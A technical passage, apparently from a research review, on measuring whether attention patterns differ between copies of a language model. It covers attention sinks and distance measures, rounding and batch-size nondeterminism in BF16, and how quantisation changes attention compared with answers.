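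The obvious remedy is to drop the first token and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. But the sink carries information too. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the first token's value vector as approximately zero. Write $s$ for the sink's weight and $\pi_j$ for the rescaled weights on the other tokens. The weighted sum that the head passes on is then

$$\sum_j a_j v_j \approx (1-s)\sum_{j>1}\pi_j v_j$$

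The more attention a head puts on the sink, the smaller its output. If the sink's weight falls from 0.95 to 0.50, the output becomes ten times as large, even if the rest of the head's attention is divided in the same proportions. Consistent with this, *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing heads with very strong sinks hardly affected accuracy on a multiple-choice exam. An average that gives every head equal weight therefore includes many heads that contribute almost nothing.

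An example shows how the sink affects the measures. A head's attention row is (0.90, 0.08, 0.01, 0.01) in one copy and (0.90, 0.01, 0.08, 0.01) in the other, where the first token is the sink. Apart from the sink, the first copy attends mainly to the second token and the other copy to the third.

| Measure | First token kept | First token dropped, rest rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.994 | 0.26 |
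| Pearson correlation | 0.991 | −0.50 |
| Frobenius distance (one row) | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| JSD | 0.045 bits | 0.45 bits |
| Same top token | Yes | No |

Every measure indicates a near-perfect match when the sink is included and a clear difference when it is removed. When two rows have the same sink weight $s$, the JSD of the full rows is exactly $1-s$ times the JSD of the remaining weights after renormalization, and here $1-s$ is one tenth.

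Both columns are informative. If the sink's value vector is zero and the other three are equally long and at right angles to each other, the two head outputs also have a cosine similarity of 0.26, so they carry quite different information. But both outputs are small, because 90% of the head's attention goes to a token that contributes nothing. Whether the difference matters depends on what later layers do with the outputs.

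### Separating the sink from the rest

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, argue that the usual measures combine how much attention a head gives the sink with how it divides the rest. They prove that if two rows both give the sink at least 0.8, their cosine similarity exceeds 0.94 and their JSD is below 0.2 bits, however the heads divide the remaining weight. In Llama-3.2-1B, the sink's average weight is 0.84.

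Dropping the sink can also change which of two patterns is closer to a third. Take $p = (0.90, 0.08, 0.02)$, $q = (0.70, 0.24, 0.06)$ and $r = (0.90, 0.02, 0.08)$, where the first entry is the sink. With the sink included, $r$ is closer to $p$, with a cosine similarity of 0.996 against 0.969 for $q$. Without it, the similarity between $q$ and $p$ rises to 1, because both split their remaining attention four to one, while the similarity between $r$ and $p$ drops to 0.47.

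They measured how often this happens in nine language models and one image model. They averaged each head's attention over 2,000 texts (or images), drew 50,000 sets of three heads from each model, and checked which of two heads was more similar to the third, with and without the sink. Dropping the sink changed the answer in 17–47% of cases, depending on the model and the measure. If the two answers were unrelated, they would differ in 50% of cases. The rates were highest for the two Llama models. All the comparisons were between heads of the same model. A head and its counterpart in a lightly quantised copy are probably much more alike, and the experiment doesn't show how often dropping the sink would change the result of comparing them.

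In 2020, Wu and colleagues found that all of GPT-2's layers except the bottom ones had very similar attention. In the smallest GPT-2, the sink takes an average of 0.68 of the attention, so that model's layers could look alike mainly because they share a sink.

Papamichalis and Ruane propose using the Aitchison distance, from a branch of statistics for data that consist of shares of a whole. It compares the logarithms of the weights after dividing each weight by the row's geometric mean $g$:

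$$d_A(p,q) = \sqrt{\sum_j\left(\ln\frac{p_j}{g(p)}-\ln\frac{q_j}{g(q)}\right)^2}$$

Since attention weights come from a softmax, this equals the ordinary distance between the two rows of attention scores before the softmax, once each row's mean has been subtracted. It splits exactly into two parts:

$$d_A(p,q)^2 = d_{\text{content}}(p,q)^2 + \big(b(p)-b(q)\big)^2, \qquad b(p)=\sqrt{\tfrac{n-1}{n}}\,\ln\frac{p_1}{g(p_2,\dots,p_n)}$$

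The content term is the Aitchison distance between the rows after dropping the sink. The other term compares how large the sink's weight is in each row relative to the typical remaining weight. In the four-token example, the distance is 2.94 with or without the sink, so all of it comes from the content term. In the three-token example, all of the distance between $p$ and $q$ comes from the sink.

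The name "sink term" is slightly misleading because the term also depends on the geometric mean of the other weights. The rows (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) have the same sink weight but different sink terms. A study should therefore report the sink's weight as well.

### What the split changes in practice

Entropy separates in a similar way. It is highest when a row spreads its weight evenly and zero when all the weight is on one token:

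$$H(p) = H_b(s) + (1-s)H(\pi)$$

$H_b(s)$ is the entropy of the split of attention between the sink and all other tokens, and $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the rescaled weights on those other tokens. Researchers treat a sharp fall in attention entropy as a warning that training may become unstable. Papamichalis and Ruane followed five sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public snapshots from throughout training, and calculated the share of the fall in entropy that was not explained by a fall in $H(\pi)$. It was 30% in the model with 70 million parameters, 53% at 160 million, 70% at 410 million, 95% at 1 billion and 79% at 1.4 billion. In the larger models, most of the apparent sharpening came from growth of the sink. Someone comparing two snapshots by entropy alone could conclude that the heads had become much more selective about the text when they were mainly attending more to the first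 token.

That calculation was exploratory. Before running the experiment, Papamichalis and Ruane predicted that a different measure, based on log-ratios between the content weights, would stay roughly flat while entropy fell. That measure changed by 57–85% in the three smaller models, and they report that the prediction was not confirmed.

The researchers also tested whether heads with similar patterns are interchangeable. If so, removing one of them should do little harm. They removed the 20% of heads whose patterns most closely matched another head's and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

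| Model | No heads removed | JSD, sink kept | JSD, sink dropped | Aitchison content distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 | 2,094 | 70.5 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.1 | 311 | 25.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-2 | 43.5 | 74.5 | 106 | 105 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 20.4 | 33.4 | 593 | 378 |

On Llama-3.2-1B, choosing heads by JSD with the sink kept was far worse than choosing them at random, where two draws gave perplexities of 187 and 296. Many heads that looked redundant had different and important functions. On GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, however, keeping the sink gave the best results of the three measures. In those models, differences in sink strength seem to distinguish real types of head.

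No measure was best in every case. After seeing the results, Papamichalis and Ruane found a rule, based on how much the sink's weight varies between heads, that correctly separated the nine language models. They then applied the rule unchanged to three new models. It was right about one and wrong about another, and the third was too close to the threshold for a prediction.

Most of the benefit on the Llama models came from dropping the sink rather than from the Aitchison distance. Across the ten models, JSD without the sink and the content distance ranked pairs of heads almost identically, with rank correlations of about 0.96 or more, but they disagreed about the nearest neighbour of 13–27% of heads. For a rough comparison of copies, JSD computed with and without the sink may be enough.

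The Aitchison distance can also mislead, because logarithms magnify differences between tiny weights. Suppose one token's weight in a four-token row falls from one in a million to one in a billion, while the other weights barely change. The head's output hardly changes, but the content distance is 5.6, almost twice the distance in the example where the head switched to a different token. If a weight rounds to zero, the distance is undefined until the researcher replaces the zero with a small number.

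Papamichalis and Ruane checked how much this affected their results and found that weights below one in a million accounted for at most 4.6% of the squared content distance in any model. However, they checked patterns averaged over many texts, and averaging smooths out extreme values. Comparing two copies on one prompt uses individual rows, where the problem could be worse, particularly if one copy runs at lower numerical precision.

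### Choices a study must report

An attention-similarity score is hard to interpret or reproduce unless the study states:

- Which texts and rows it used, including the length of the prompts and whether it compared every position or only the last.
- Which measure it used and in what units. A JSD of 0.14 in natural-logarithm units is the same as 0.20 bits.
- How it treated sinks, and how much weight they held. The sink isn't always the first token alone: nearly half of the heads in BERT-base give most of their attention to a separator token. In the tests by Papamichalis and Ruane, treating the first four tokens as the sink instead of just the first changed 1–21% of verdicts by JSD.
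- Whether it averaged the patterns before comparing them or averaged the distances afterwards, and how far the most-changed heads moved.
- How it paired the heads, how many candidates each head had, and what score the same procedure gives for equivalent copies.
- The numerical precision of each copy, and any value substituted for weights of zero.

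## Copies with the same weights: sampling temperature and rounding error

Two runs of the same weights on the same prompt are the simplest copies to compare, and they show how much attention varies when the model hasn't changed.

### What temperature changes

Temperature acts only after the layers have processed the prefix. The last layer's output becomes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The software then divides the logits by the temperature, converts them to probabilities and draws a token. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, write the probability of token $v$ as

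$$\pi(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

where $z_v$ is the token's logit and $T$ is the temperature. By the time $T$ enters the calculation, every head has already computed its attention pattern. With exact arithmetic, two runs on the same prefix therefore have identical attention patterns in every head, whatever their temperatures. The first thing that can differ is the drawn token.

Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance of coming next, with logits of 2.0 and 1.8. At temperature 1, the first has a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.2}) = 0.55$ and the second 0.45. Two independent draws then differ with probability $2 \times 0.55 \times 0.45$, or about half the time.

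| Temperature | First token | Second token | Chance that two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 48% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 50% |

The attention patterns are the same in every row of the table.

In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) recorded the logits of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it responded to 500 creative prompts. Temperature never changed which token ranked first at a given step, because dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order. But it greatly changed which tokens were sampled. At a temperature of 0.8, the sampled token was outside the 100 most likely in 0.09% of positions. At 1.5, it was outside the 200 most likely in 88% of positions. Temperature is probably not the only cause of that jump, because the text at 1.5 was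 mostly incoherent, and incoherent text gives a model little basis for predicting the next token.

### After the first different token

Once two runs draw different tokens, they process different text, and their attention patterns can differ for that reason alone. Let $A_c(x)$ be the attention patterns of copy $c$ on text $x$, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the texts that the two copies produced, including the prompt. Then

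$$A_1(x_1) - A_2(x_2) = \underbrace{A_1(x_1) - A_2(x_1)}_{\text{different processing}} + \underbrace{A_2(x_1) - A_2(x_2)}_{\text{different input}}$$

For two runs of the same weights, the first part is zero, apart from rounding, and the entire difference comes from the text. (The second part is hard to interpret anyway, since the 60th token may be a verb in one text and a comma in the other.)

Runs of the same model can diverge within the first few tokens. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents, which are models that search and edit files and run commands to fix software. They ran each agent ten times on each of 500 tasks. For DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first difference between two runs was the 5th token at its default temperature of 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely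 token. For Qwen3-32B, the median was the 9th token at temperature 0.6 and the 32nd at temperature 0. Differences this early probably come before the agent has run any command, so rounding is the likely cause at temperature 0.

In one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

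The two transcripts contain different reasoning in the everyday sense, even though the copies process text in the same way. If either copy were given the other's text up to the point where they diverged, it would continue in much the same way. Comparing attention over the complete runs would show large differences, all caused by one near-arbitrary choice of word.

Teacher forcing removes this problem if researchers run both copies on each transcript in turn. Each comparison then isolates differences in processing. Using both transcripts matters when the weights differ, because each copy may behave more typically on text it wrote itself.

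However, teacher forcing hides differences in what the copies would have written on their own. With identical weights, it gives a near-perfect match even when one run solved the task and the other failed. It can also hide real differences between copies with different weights. In the earlier example, the prompt gives a meeting date and later corrects it. If the transcript already contains the sentence "So the meeting is now on Thursday", both copies can attend to "Thursday" when they answer, even if one of them would have missed the correction on its own. A forced comparison is most informative at the points where the transcript commits to a conclusion, before the text states it.

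Free-running copies still share the prompt, so researchers could compare how much attention each copy gives to each part of it while writing the final answer. That would show which evidence each run drew on, but it couldn't tell whether the copies themselves differed or only the text they had generated.

### Why the same weights give different numbers

Models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds every intermediate result. The 32-bit format, FP32, keeps 23 binary digits after the leading 1. FP16 keeps 10, and BF16, which is more common in current models, keeps only 7 but covers a wider range. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart.

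Rounding makes the order of addition matter. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the first two gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If we add 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds down to 1 again. In FP32, both orders give the same answer.

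Graphics processors (GPUs) split the long sums in a transformer into pieces and add the pieces together. How they split a sum depends on the type and number of GPUs and on how many prompts they process at once (the batch size). A commercial service groups requests as they arrive, so the result for one user's prompt can depend on how many other people are using the service. Wu and Xu ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in BF16 on 500 questions, first one at a time and then in batches of 50. The logit that changed most moved by 0.28 on average, and the most likely token changed on 1.0% of prompts.

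This variation is repeatable, unlike the randomness of sampling. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports that changing the batch size from 1 to 8 moved the scores of Qwen3-4B's answer options by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75. Repeating the same batches on 11 questions gave identical scores. Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, had Qwen3-0.6B generate up to 128 tokens per prompt in BF16. An exact rerun changed none of 60 outputs, but processing the prompts in batches of four changed 69% of 150 outputs. Putting filler tokens before the prompt and telling the model to ignore them changed 68%.

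Another source of differences is the cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the software doesn't have to recompute them. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) turned off the cache in three models running in FP16, and the generated text changed on every maths problem. In FP32, no tokens changed. They also point out that in many models several heads share the same keys and values. A rounding error in a shared key can therefore alter several attention patterns at once, so small changes in eight heads that share a key aren't eight independent signs of divergence.

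### Why near-ties flip

An error in the logits changes the text only if it puts a different token first. In the earlier example, the two logits were 0.2 apart. Wu and Xu measured the largest logit change across the whole vocabulary, which averaged 0.28. That is larger than the gap, but two particular tokens usually move less. When the leading token is five points ahead, errors of this size don't change which token comes first.

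Yuan and colleagues show such a flip. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, after the same text, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They tested four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, outputs differed between combinations on more than 90% of a set of maths problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Its accuracy on a harder maths contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in BF16 and 0 in FP32. The contest has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points and 9 points is about three answers.

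Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16 on the same GPU at temperature 0. TinyLlama-1.1B gave different outputs on 59 of 100 maths word problems. The gap between the top two logits was about 0.04 at the step where the outputs first differed, compared with 5.7 for the problems where the outputs agreed. In 30 of the 59 cases, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16.

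Part of that contrast comes from the design. For problems where the outputs agreed, the researchers measured the gap at a randomly chosen step, but a small error can change the winner only at a step where the gap is small. Khan and Kumar R counted the gaps at all steps, which allows a fairer comparison. All 296 first differences in their experiment occurred where the gap was 0.375 or less, and only 10.9% of positions had a gap that small.

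Reasoning models appear to be more sensitive to rounding error. Yuan and colleagues found that these models' top two tokens were often very close in probability. On the contest problems, the output length of the reasoning model above had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across the 12 combinations, compared with 211 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048, so they had more chances to diverge and more room for their output lengths to vary.

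Du and colleagues report that at matched sizes, reasoning models agreed exactly 10 to 15 percentage points less often than instruction-tuned models and had 1.7 times as many steps with a gap below 0.001. These differences may be due more to numerical failure than to reasoning, because the Qwen models they tested at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters disagreed between BF16 and FP16 on every maths problem and produced invalid numbers in their FP16 layers. It is plausible that long chains of thought contain more close decisions, but that explanation needs a cleaner test.

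A model can write different text and still get the same result. On a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote the same tokens in both formats only 26% of the time, but its programs had the same pass-or-fail result on 98% of problems. On maths problems, however, 19% of its answers were right in one format and wrong in the other, even though its overall accuracy was 27% in one and 28% in the other.

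### What rounding does inside the model

Du and colleagues also examined where in TinyLlama the BF16 and FP16 runs diverged. They applied the model's output step to the internal state after each layer to find the token that would have ranked first if the model had stopped there. On the problems with different outputs, this token was the same in both formats 93–100% of the time up to the second-to-last layer, but only 76% of the time after the last layer. The top two tokens were nearly always the same pair in both formats, and only their order changed.

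The internal error was similar in size whether or not the copies diverged. Just before the output step, the distance between the BF16 and FP16 states was 1.02 on the problems that diverged and 1.14 on those that didn't. At the first generated token, the error was below 1.3% of the state's size in every layer. The copies' internal states were therefore almost the same when they chose different words, and their attention patterns probably were too.

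In a patching experiment that bears more directly on attention, they gave the BF16 run the keys and values that the FP16 run had stored. Its next token changed to the FP16 choice in 47.5% of the 59 diverging cases, so rounding errors in the keys and values can decide a near-tie. But the experiment swapped keys and values together, so it doesn't show whether the token changed because of the attention patterns or the information they carried.

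*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) separates changed processing from changed input most clearly. A probe is a small classifier that detects a property of the text from a model's internal state. Khatri trained 768 probes to judge the sentiment of film reviews or recognise spam, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. He then changed the batch size or the numerical format and counted how often a probe's classification of the same example changed.

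At the end of the prompt, where both runs had processed identical text, 0.08% of verdicts changed. At the 20th generated token, 0.15% changed where the two runs' tokens matched at every position checked, and 12.9% changed where they did not. Khatri checked only four positions, so some runs counted as matching may have differed briefly between them. In FP32, changing the batch size altered none of about 202,000 verdicts.

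The internal states followed the same pattern. Changing the batch size in BF16 changed the state at the end of the prompt by about 1% of its size in Llama and Qwen and 0.5% in Gemma. In FP16, the change was about 0.15% for Llama and Qwen. The error was only 1.6 times as large in deeper layers as in early ones. CKA, which compares how two runs arrange a whole set of inputs, was at least 0.995 at the end of the prompt. By the 20th generated token, when a quarter of the BF16 runs were on different tokens, the median CKA had fallen to 0.64. The two copies were the same model run with different batch sizes, but someone who saw only the 0.64 might conclude that their representations were substantially different.

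### A noise floor for attention

None of these studies measured attention patterns. Yuan et al. and Bjarnason et al. compared outputs, Du et al. compared outputs and internal states, and Khatri compared internal states and probe outputs. *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (2024) comes closest, but it measured attention outputs on random vectors, not attention patterns on real text. We therefore have to estimate the noise floor for attention patterns indirectly from the available evidence.

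Wu and Xu prove a bound that helps. They state it for next-token probabilities, but it holds for any softmax, including the one that produces attention weights. If rounding changes the score for position $j$ by $\delta_j$, and the row of weights changes from $a$ to $a'$, then

$$\frac12\sum_j |a'_j - a_j| \le \frac{\max_j \delta_j - \min_j \delta_j}{4}$$

The left side is the share of the row's attention that moves to other positions. If the errors lie between −0.05 and 0.05, at most 2.5% of the attention can move. When two scores are nearly tied, a small error can change which token is most likely, but it changes attention weights only slightly. It can also change which positions rank highest, so a measure based on the top-ranked positions needs a higher noise floor than one based on the weights themselves.

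The floor also depends on the head. BF16 numbers between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, so rounding a score in that range can change it by up to 0.25 in either direction, which by the same bound could move up to 12.5% of the attention. A single threshold for all heads would be too strict for heads with large scores and too lenient for the others.

Extracting the patterns can change the computation. Most models run with fused attention, a fast method that never stores the complete pattern, so researchers usually switch to the slower "eager" method, which calculates and rounds the whole pattern before using it. In FP32, Wu and Xu found that the two methods agreed to within 0.0001 in every logit. In BF16, the largest logit difference averaged 2.08, and the most likely token changed on 8.0% of prompts. These effects were much larger than those they found for batch size. If one copy runs with fused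 attention and the other with eager attention, the difference between the methods could easily exceed the difference between the copies.

A model's logits can also depend on how many tokens it processes in each pass. Teacher forcing normally processes a whole transcript in one pass, while generation processes one token at a time. Khan and Kumar R compared one-token passes with passes of several tokens at 2,459 positions and never got exactly the same logits. Researchers should therefore process the text the same way for both copies, rather than compare a pattern saved during generation with one from a forced pass.

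With the same text, software, hardware and batch, the noise floor is normally zero. A more realistic floor comes from running the original model on the same text at several batch sizes and recording how much each head's pattern varies. In BF16, the internal states change by about 1%, so most heads would probably vary only slightly, but nobody has published this measurement. FP32 should bring the floor close to zero and make small differences easier to detect, but it uses roughly twice the memory.

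Freely generated reruns should not set the noise floor. Their attention patterns differ mainly because their texts do, so a threshold based on them could be high enough to hide real differences between copies. The reruns should also share one number format, because converting a model to BF16 or FP16 rounds its weights as well as its arithmetic. When Du and colleagues stored TinyLlama's weights in these two formats but did all the calculations in FP32, the outputs still differed on 12 of 100 problems.

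## Copies with quantised weights

Quantisation is a convenient test of the routing view because engineers can choose how much to change the weights. If attention reveals how a copy reasons, attention and behaviour should shift together as engineers remove bits, and the answer should change on the prompts where attention shifts most. In the published results, both attention and behaviour break down at very low precision, but at higher precision one often changes without the other.

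### How removing bits changes a head

Quantisation methods usually divide the weights into small groups and store each weight as one of a few evenly spaced values. With $b$ bits there are $2^b$ values to choose from. If the weights in a group run from $L$ to $U$, the spacing $\Delta$ and the stored weight $\hat w$ are

$$\Delta = \frac{U-L}{2^b-1}, \qquad \hat w = L + \Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w-L}{\Delta}\right)$$

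Suppose a group of weights ranges from −0.8 to 1.2 and includes the weight 0.1. That weight is stored as 0.102 at 8 bits, 0.133 at 4 bits, and −0.133 at 2 bits, which has the wrong sign.

Errors in the query and key weights alter the attention scores. Let $x_i$ be the vector that enters a head at position $i$, written as a row, let $W_Q$ and $W_K$ be the weights that produce queries and keys, and let $E_Q$ and $E_K$ be their quantisation errors. For the same inputs, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ changes by

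$$\frac{x_i\left(E_Q W_K^\top + W_Q E_K^\top + E_Q E_K^\top\right)x_j^\top}{\sqrt d}$$

The value weights don't appear in this formula, so quantising them in one layer doesn't change that layer's attention patterns, however badly it degrades the heads' outputs. The resulting errors can affect attention patterns in later layers, but only through the residual stream.

At 5 or 6 bits there is little for any measure to find. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B answer 15 prompts and then fed its answers to a copy stored in an average of 5.7 bits per weight. The two agreed on the most likely next token at 98.1% of 6,531 positions, and the disagreements were minor, such as synonyms and punctuation. They also measured how much probability two copies place on the same tokens:

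$$\sum_v \min\big(p(v),\, q(v)\big)$$

Here $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy give to token $v$. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average was 99.4% with a 5.6-bit copy and 93.8% with a standard 4-bit copy.

The damage depends on the quantisation method as well as the number of bits. Some methods force the stored values to be symmetric around zero, which wastes some of them when the weights are not. With that restriction, the same Llama model needed 7.0 bits instead of 5.5 to keep 99% of its probability in common with the original.

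### Attention agreement from 8 bits down to 2

In *Q-BERT*, Shen, Dong and colleagues (2019) compared the attention of the original BERT with that of two copies whose weights were stored in 4 bits. One copy used a single range of values for each whole weight matrix, and the other used a separate range for each of many small groups of weights. For each head, they measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the one-sided quantity from which JSD is built, between the original's attention and the copy's. The copy with separate ranges had attention closer to the original's in every layer on all four tasks. It was also more accurate, scoring 92.7% on a sentiment task, against 85.7% for the other copy and 93.0% for the original.

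Attention distance correctly ranked two copies with the same number of bits. But Shen and colleagues averaged the distances over thousands of texts and gave no scores for individual texts. They also fine-tuned the copies as part of quantisation, so some of the distance may come from the extra training.

Rababah and colleagues made a much wider comparison in *TopoQuant*. They quantised Llama-3.2-3B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B into eight formats, ranging from 8 bits to 2. They ran each original and its copies on 500 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC (school science), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). In each layer, they averaged the attention from the prompt's last token over all heads and compared the tokens that received the most. The table gives the results on ARC for five of the formats.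 The first number in each cell is how often the original and the copy had the same top token, and the second is the overlap between their top three.

| Format | Llama-3.2-3B | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.74 |
| 5 bits (mixed) | 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.75 / 0.73 |
| 4 bits (mixed) | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
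| 3 bits (mixed) | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.87 / 0.93 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.70 |
| 2 bits (mixed) | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.74 / 0.86 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.58 |

Attention agreement falls slowly as the number of bits decreases, then drops sharply between 3 bits and 2. Agreement also depends on the benchmark. On HellaSwag, Vicuna's 2-bit copy still had the same top token as the original 98% of the time.

Rababah and colleagues describe agreement from 8 to 5 bits as typically above 0.98. That fits Vicuna and Mistral at 8 bits but not the Llama models, which range from 0.67 to 0.88 across the three benchmarks. Of the 48 top-token figures between 8 and 5 bits, only 11 are above 0.98. They also suggest that mid-sized models preserve their attention patterns better than small ones, but the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, did about as badly as the smallest.

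8-bit rounding is unlikely to have changed the top token in a quarter of cases. By the formula above, the values at 4 bits are 17 times as far apart as at 8 bits, yet the agreement for Llama-3.2-3B on ARC hardly changed, from 0.74 to 0.73. If rounding had caused the disagreement at 8 bits, agreement should have been far lower at 4. More plausibly, the original Llama models differed from all their copies in some other way, such as the software or how it split the prompt into tokens. If so, the drop from the 8-bit figure is more informative than the figure itself.

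The paper's other main claim is that the weights alone can predict "behavioral shift". The researchers recorded how the rows of each query, key and value matrix join into clusters as the similarity threshold is relaxed, and measured how much quantisation changed this structure. A model given these measurements, the quantisation format and the rough position of the layer predicted up to 85% of the variation in attention agreement. On the same benchmark, the best figure was 72% with only the format and position, and 41% with only the measurements of structure.

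However, this experiment uses top-three attention overlap as its measure of behavioural shift. The result therefore shows that changes in the weights predict changes in attention, which is unsurprising because the weights produce the attention, but it doesn't show that changes in attention predict changes in answers.

### Comparing attention with answers

Much of the same team studied answers separately in *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026), using the same four models, formats and benchmarks. They point out that two copies can have equal accuracy and still get different questions right, so they report correctness agreement, which is the share of questions that both the original and the copy answer correctly.

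They treat the remaining share as the rate at which decisions flip, but it also includes questions that both copies got wrong. If the accuracies are $a_0$ and $a_q$ and the correctness agreement is $c$, the share of questions that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right is

$$a_0 + a_q - 2c$$

For the 6-bit copy of Mistral on ARC, $c$ is 0.682, and the paper gives a flip rate of 31.8%. The share that changed is 15.4%, calculated from $c$ and the two accuracies, 0.808 and 0.710.

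The next table shows the answers alongside the attention results from *TopoQuant*, again on ARC. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the published accuracies.

| Model | Same top attended token, 8 → 2 bits | Both right, 8 → 2 bits | Changed between right and wrong, 8 → 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.61 | 57.3% → 50.2% | 22% → 28% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.99 → 0.74 | 51.0% → 47.5% | 27% → 29% |
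| Mistral-7B | 0.99 → 0.66 | 67.8% → 65.3% | 16% → 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 → 0.61 | 62.0% → 59.3% | 21% → 25% |

Within each model, attention and answers both moved further from the original at 2 bits than at 8 bits. Across models, larger drops in attention agreement went with smaller rises in changed answers, the opposite of what the routing view predicts. Mistral's attention agreement fell by 0.33 and its share of changed answers rose by 2 percentage points. For Llama-3.2-3B, attention agreement fell by 0.13 and the share of changed answers rose by 6 points. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and comparing the 8-bit and 2-bit copies directly might reveal more changed answers than these totals do. Still, the same drop in attention agreement clearly doesn't go with the same change in answers in every model.

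The 8-bit results also need some caution, because the originals and the copies were probably evaluated in slightly different ways. On ARC, the 8-bit copies of Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral and Llama-3.1-8B scored 10 to 17 points below the originals, while the 8-bit copy of Vicuna scored 10 points above its original. Perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text rose by 25–26% in all four models at 8 bits, but by only another 1–3% between 8 bits and the mixed 4-bit format. Nothing in Helcig and colleagues' measurements suggests that light quantisation does so much damage.

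In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Vicuna and its 6-bit copy both scored 52% on WinoGrande, but they were both right on only 29.4% of questions, so 45% of questions changed between right and wrong. In *TopoQuant*, the same pair had the same top attended token 99% of the time. Many answers changed, then, while attention barely changed by this measure. A small difference in scoring could have caused many of those changes, because WinoGrande questions have two options and both copies were close to guessing.

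### Facts lost at 4 bits

A better test is to look at attention on the prompts that a copy gets wrong. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, by Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), does this for factual recall. The researchers used prompts such as "The capital of [country] is" and quantised models with GPTQ, a common method that chooses the stored weights to keep each layer's output close to the original. Llama-3.1-8B completed 7,777 prompts correctly at 16 bits, and its 4-bit copy got 2,116 of them (27%) wrong.

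Even on the 2,116 lost facts, the entropy of the 4-bit copy's attention was only slightly above the original's. At 2 bits, entropy was high in every layer, meaning the heads did not concentrate their attention. The JSD from the original rose sharply at the last token of the subject, where the model retrieves facts about that subject, so the heads were also attending to the wrong places.

At 4 bits, the copy's attention was closer on average to the original's for facts it had kept than for facts it had lost, so attention may partly reflect individual errors. But the two groups could still overlap a great deal, and the researchers didn't test whether the JSD on a single prompt could predict a wrong answer.

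Their causal experiments show why attention changed so little. They patched the original's internal state after a given layer, at a given token, into the quantised run. At 4 bits, patching the last token of the subject in an early layer made the right answer much more likely again, so the rest of the quantised network could evidently still use a clean signal. At 2 bits, the same patch did almost nothing, because the later layers could not pass the information on.

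They also set individual states to zero to see which ones the answer depended on. The 4-bit copy's answer depended on the same token and layers as the original's, although zeroing those states had a weaker effect. The 2-bit copy's answer did not depend mainly on any particular token or layers.

Zhou and colleagues call the 4-bit failure "signal degradation" and the 2-bit failure "computation collapse". In the 4-bit copy, the right answer usually stayed among the five most likely tokens, but another token became slightly more likely. In the 2-bit copy, the right answer's rank fell into the thousands, and the model mostly produced common tokens such as "the" and full stops.

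The distinction also predicted which copies could be repaired without retraining. Keeping the first two layers of Llama at 8 bits and the rest at 4 recovered 68% of the lost facts. Amplifying the output of the most confident layer raised this to 75%. Nothing similar worked at 2 bits. When the researchers stored only the first layer in 2 bits and left the rest untouched, Llama lost 35% of the facts that the 4-bit copy had kept. With the first six layers in 2 bits, it lost 97%, even though the other 26 layers were at full precision.

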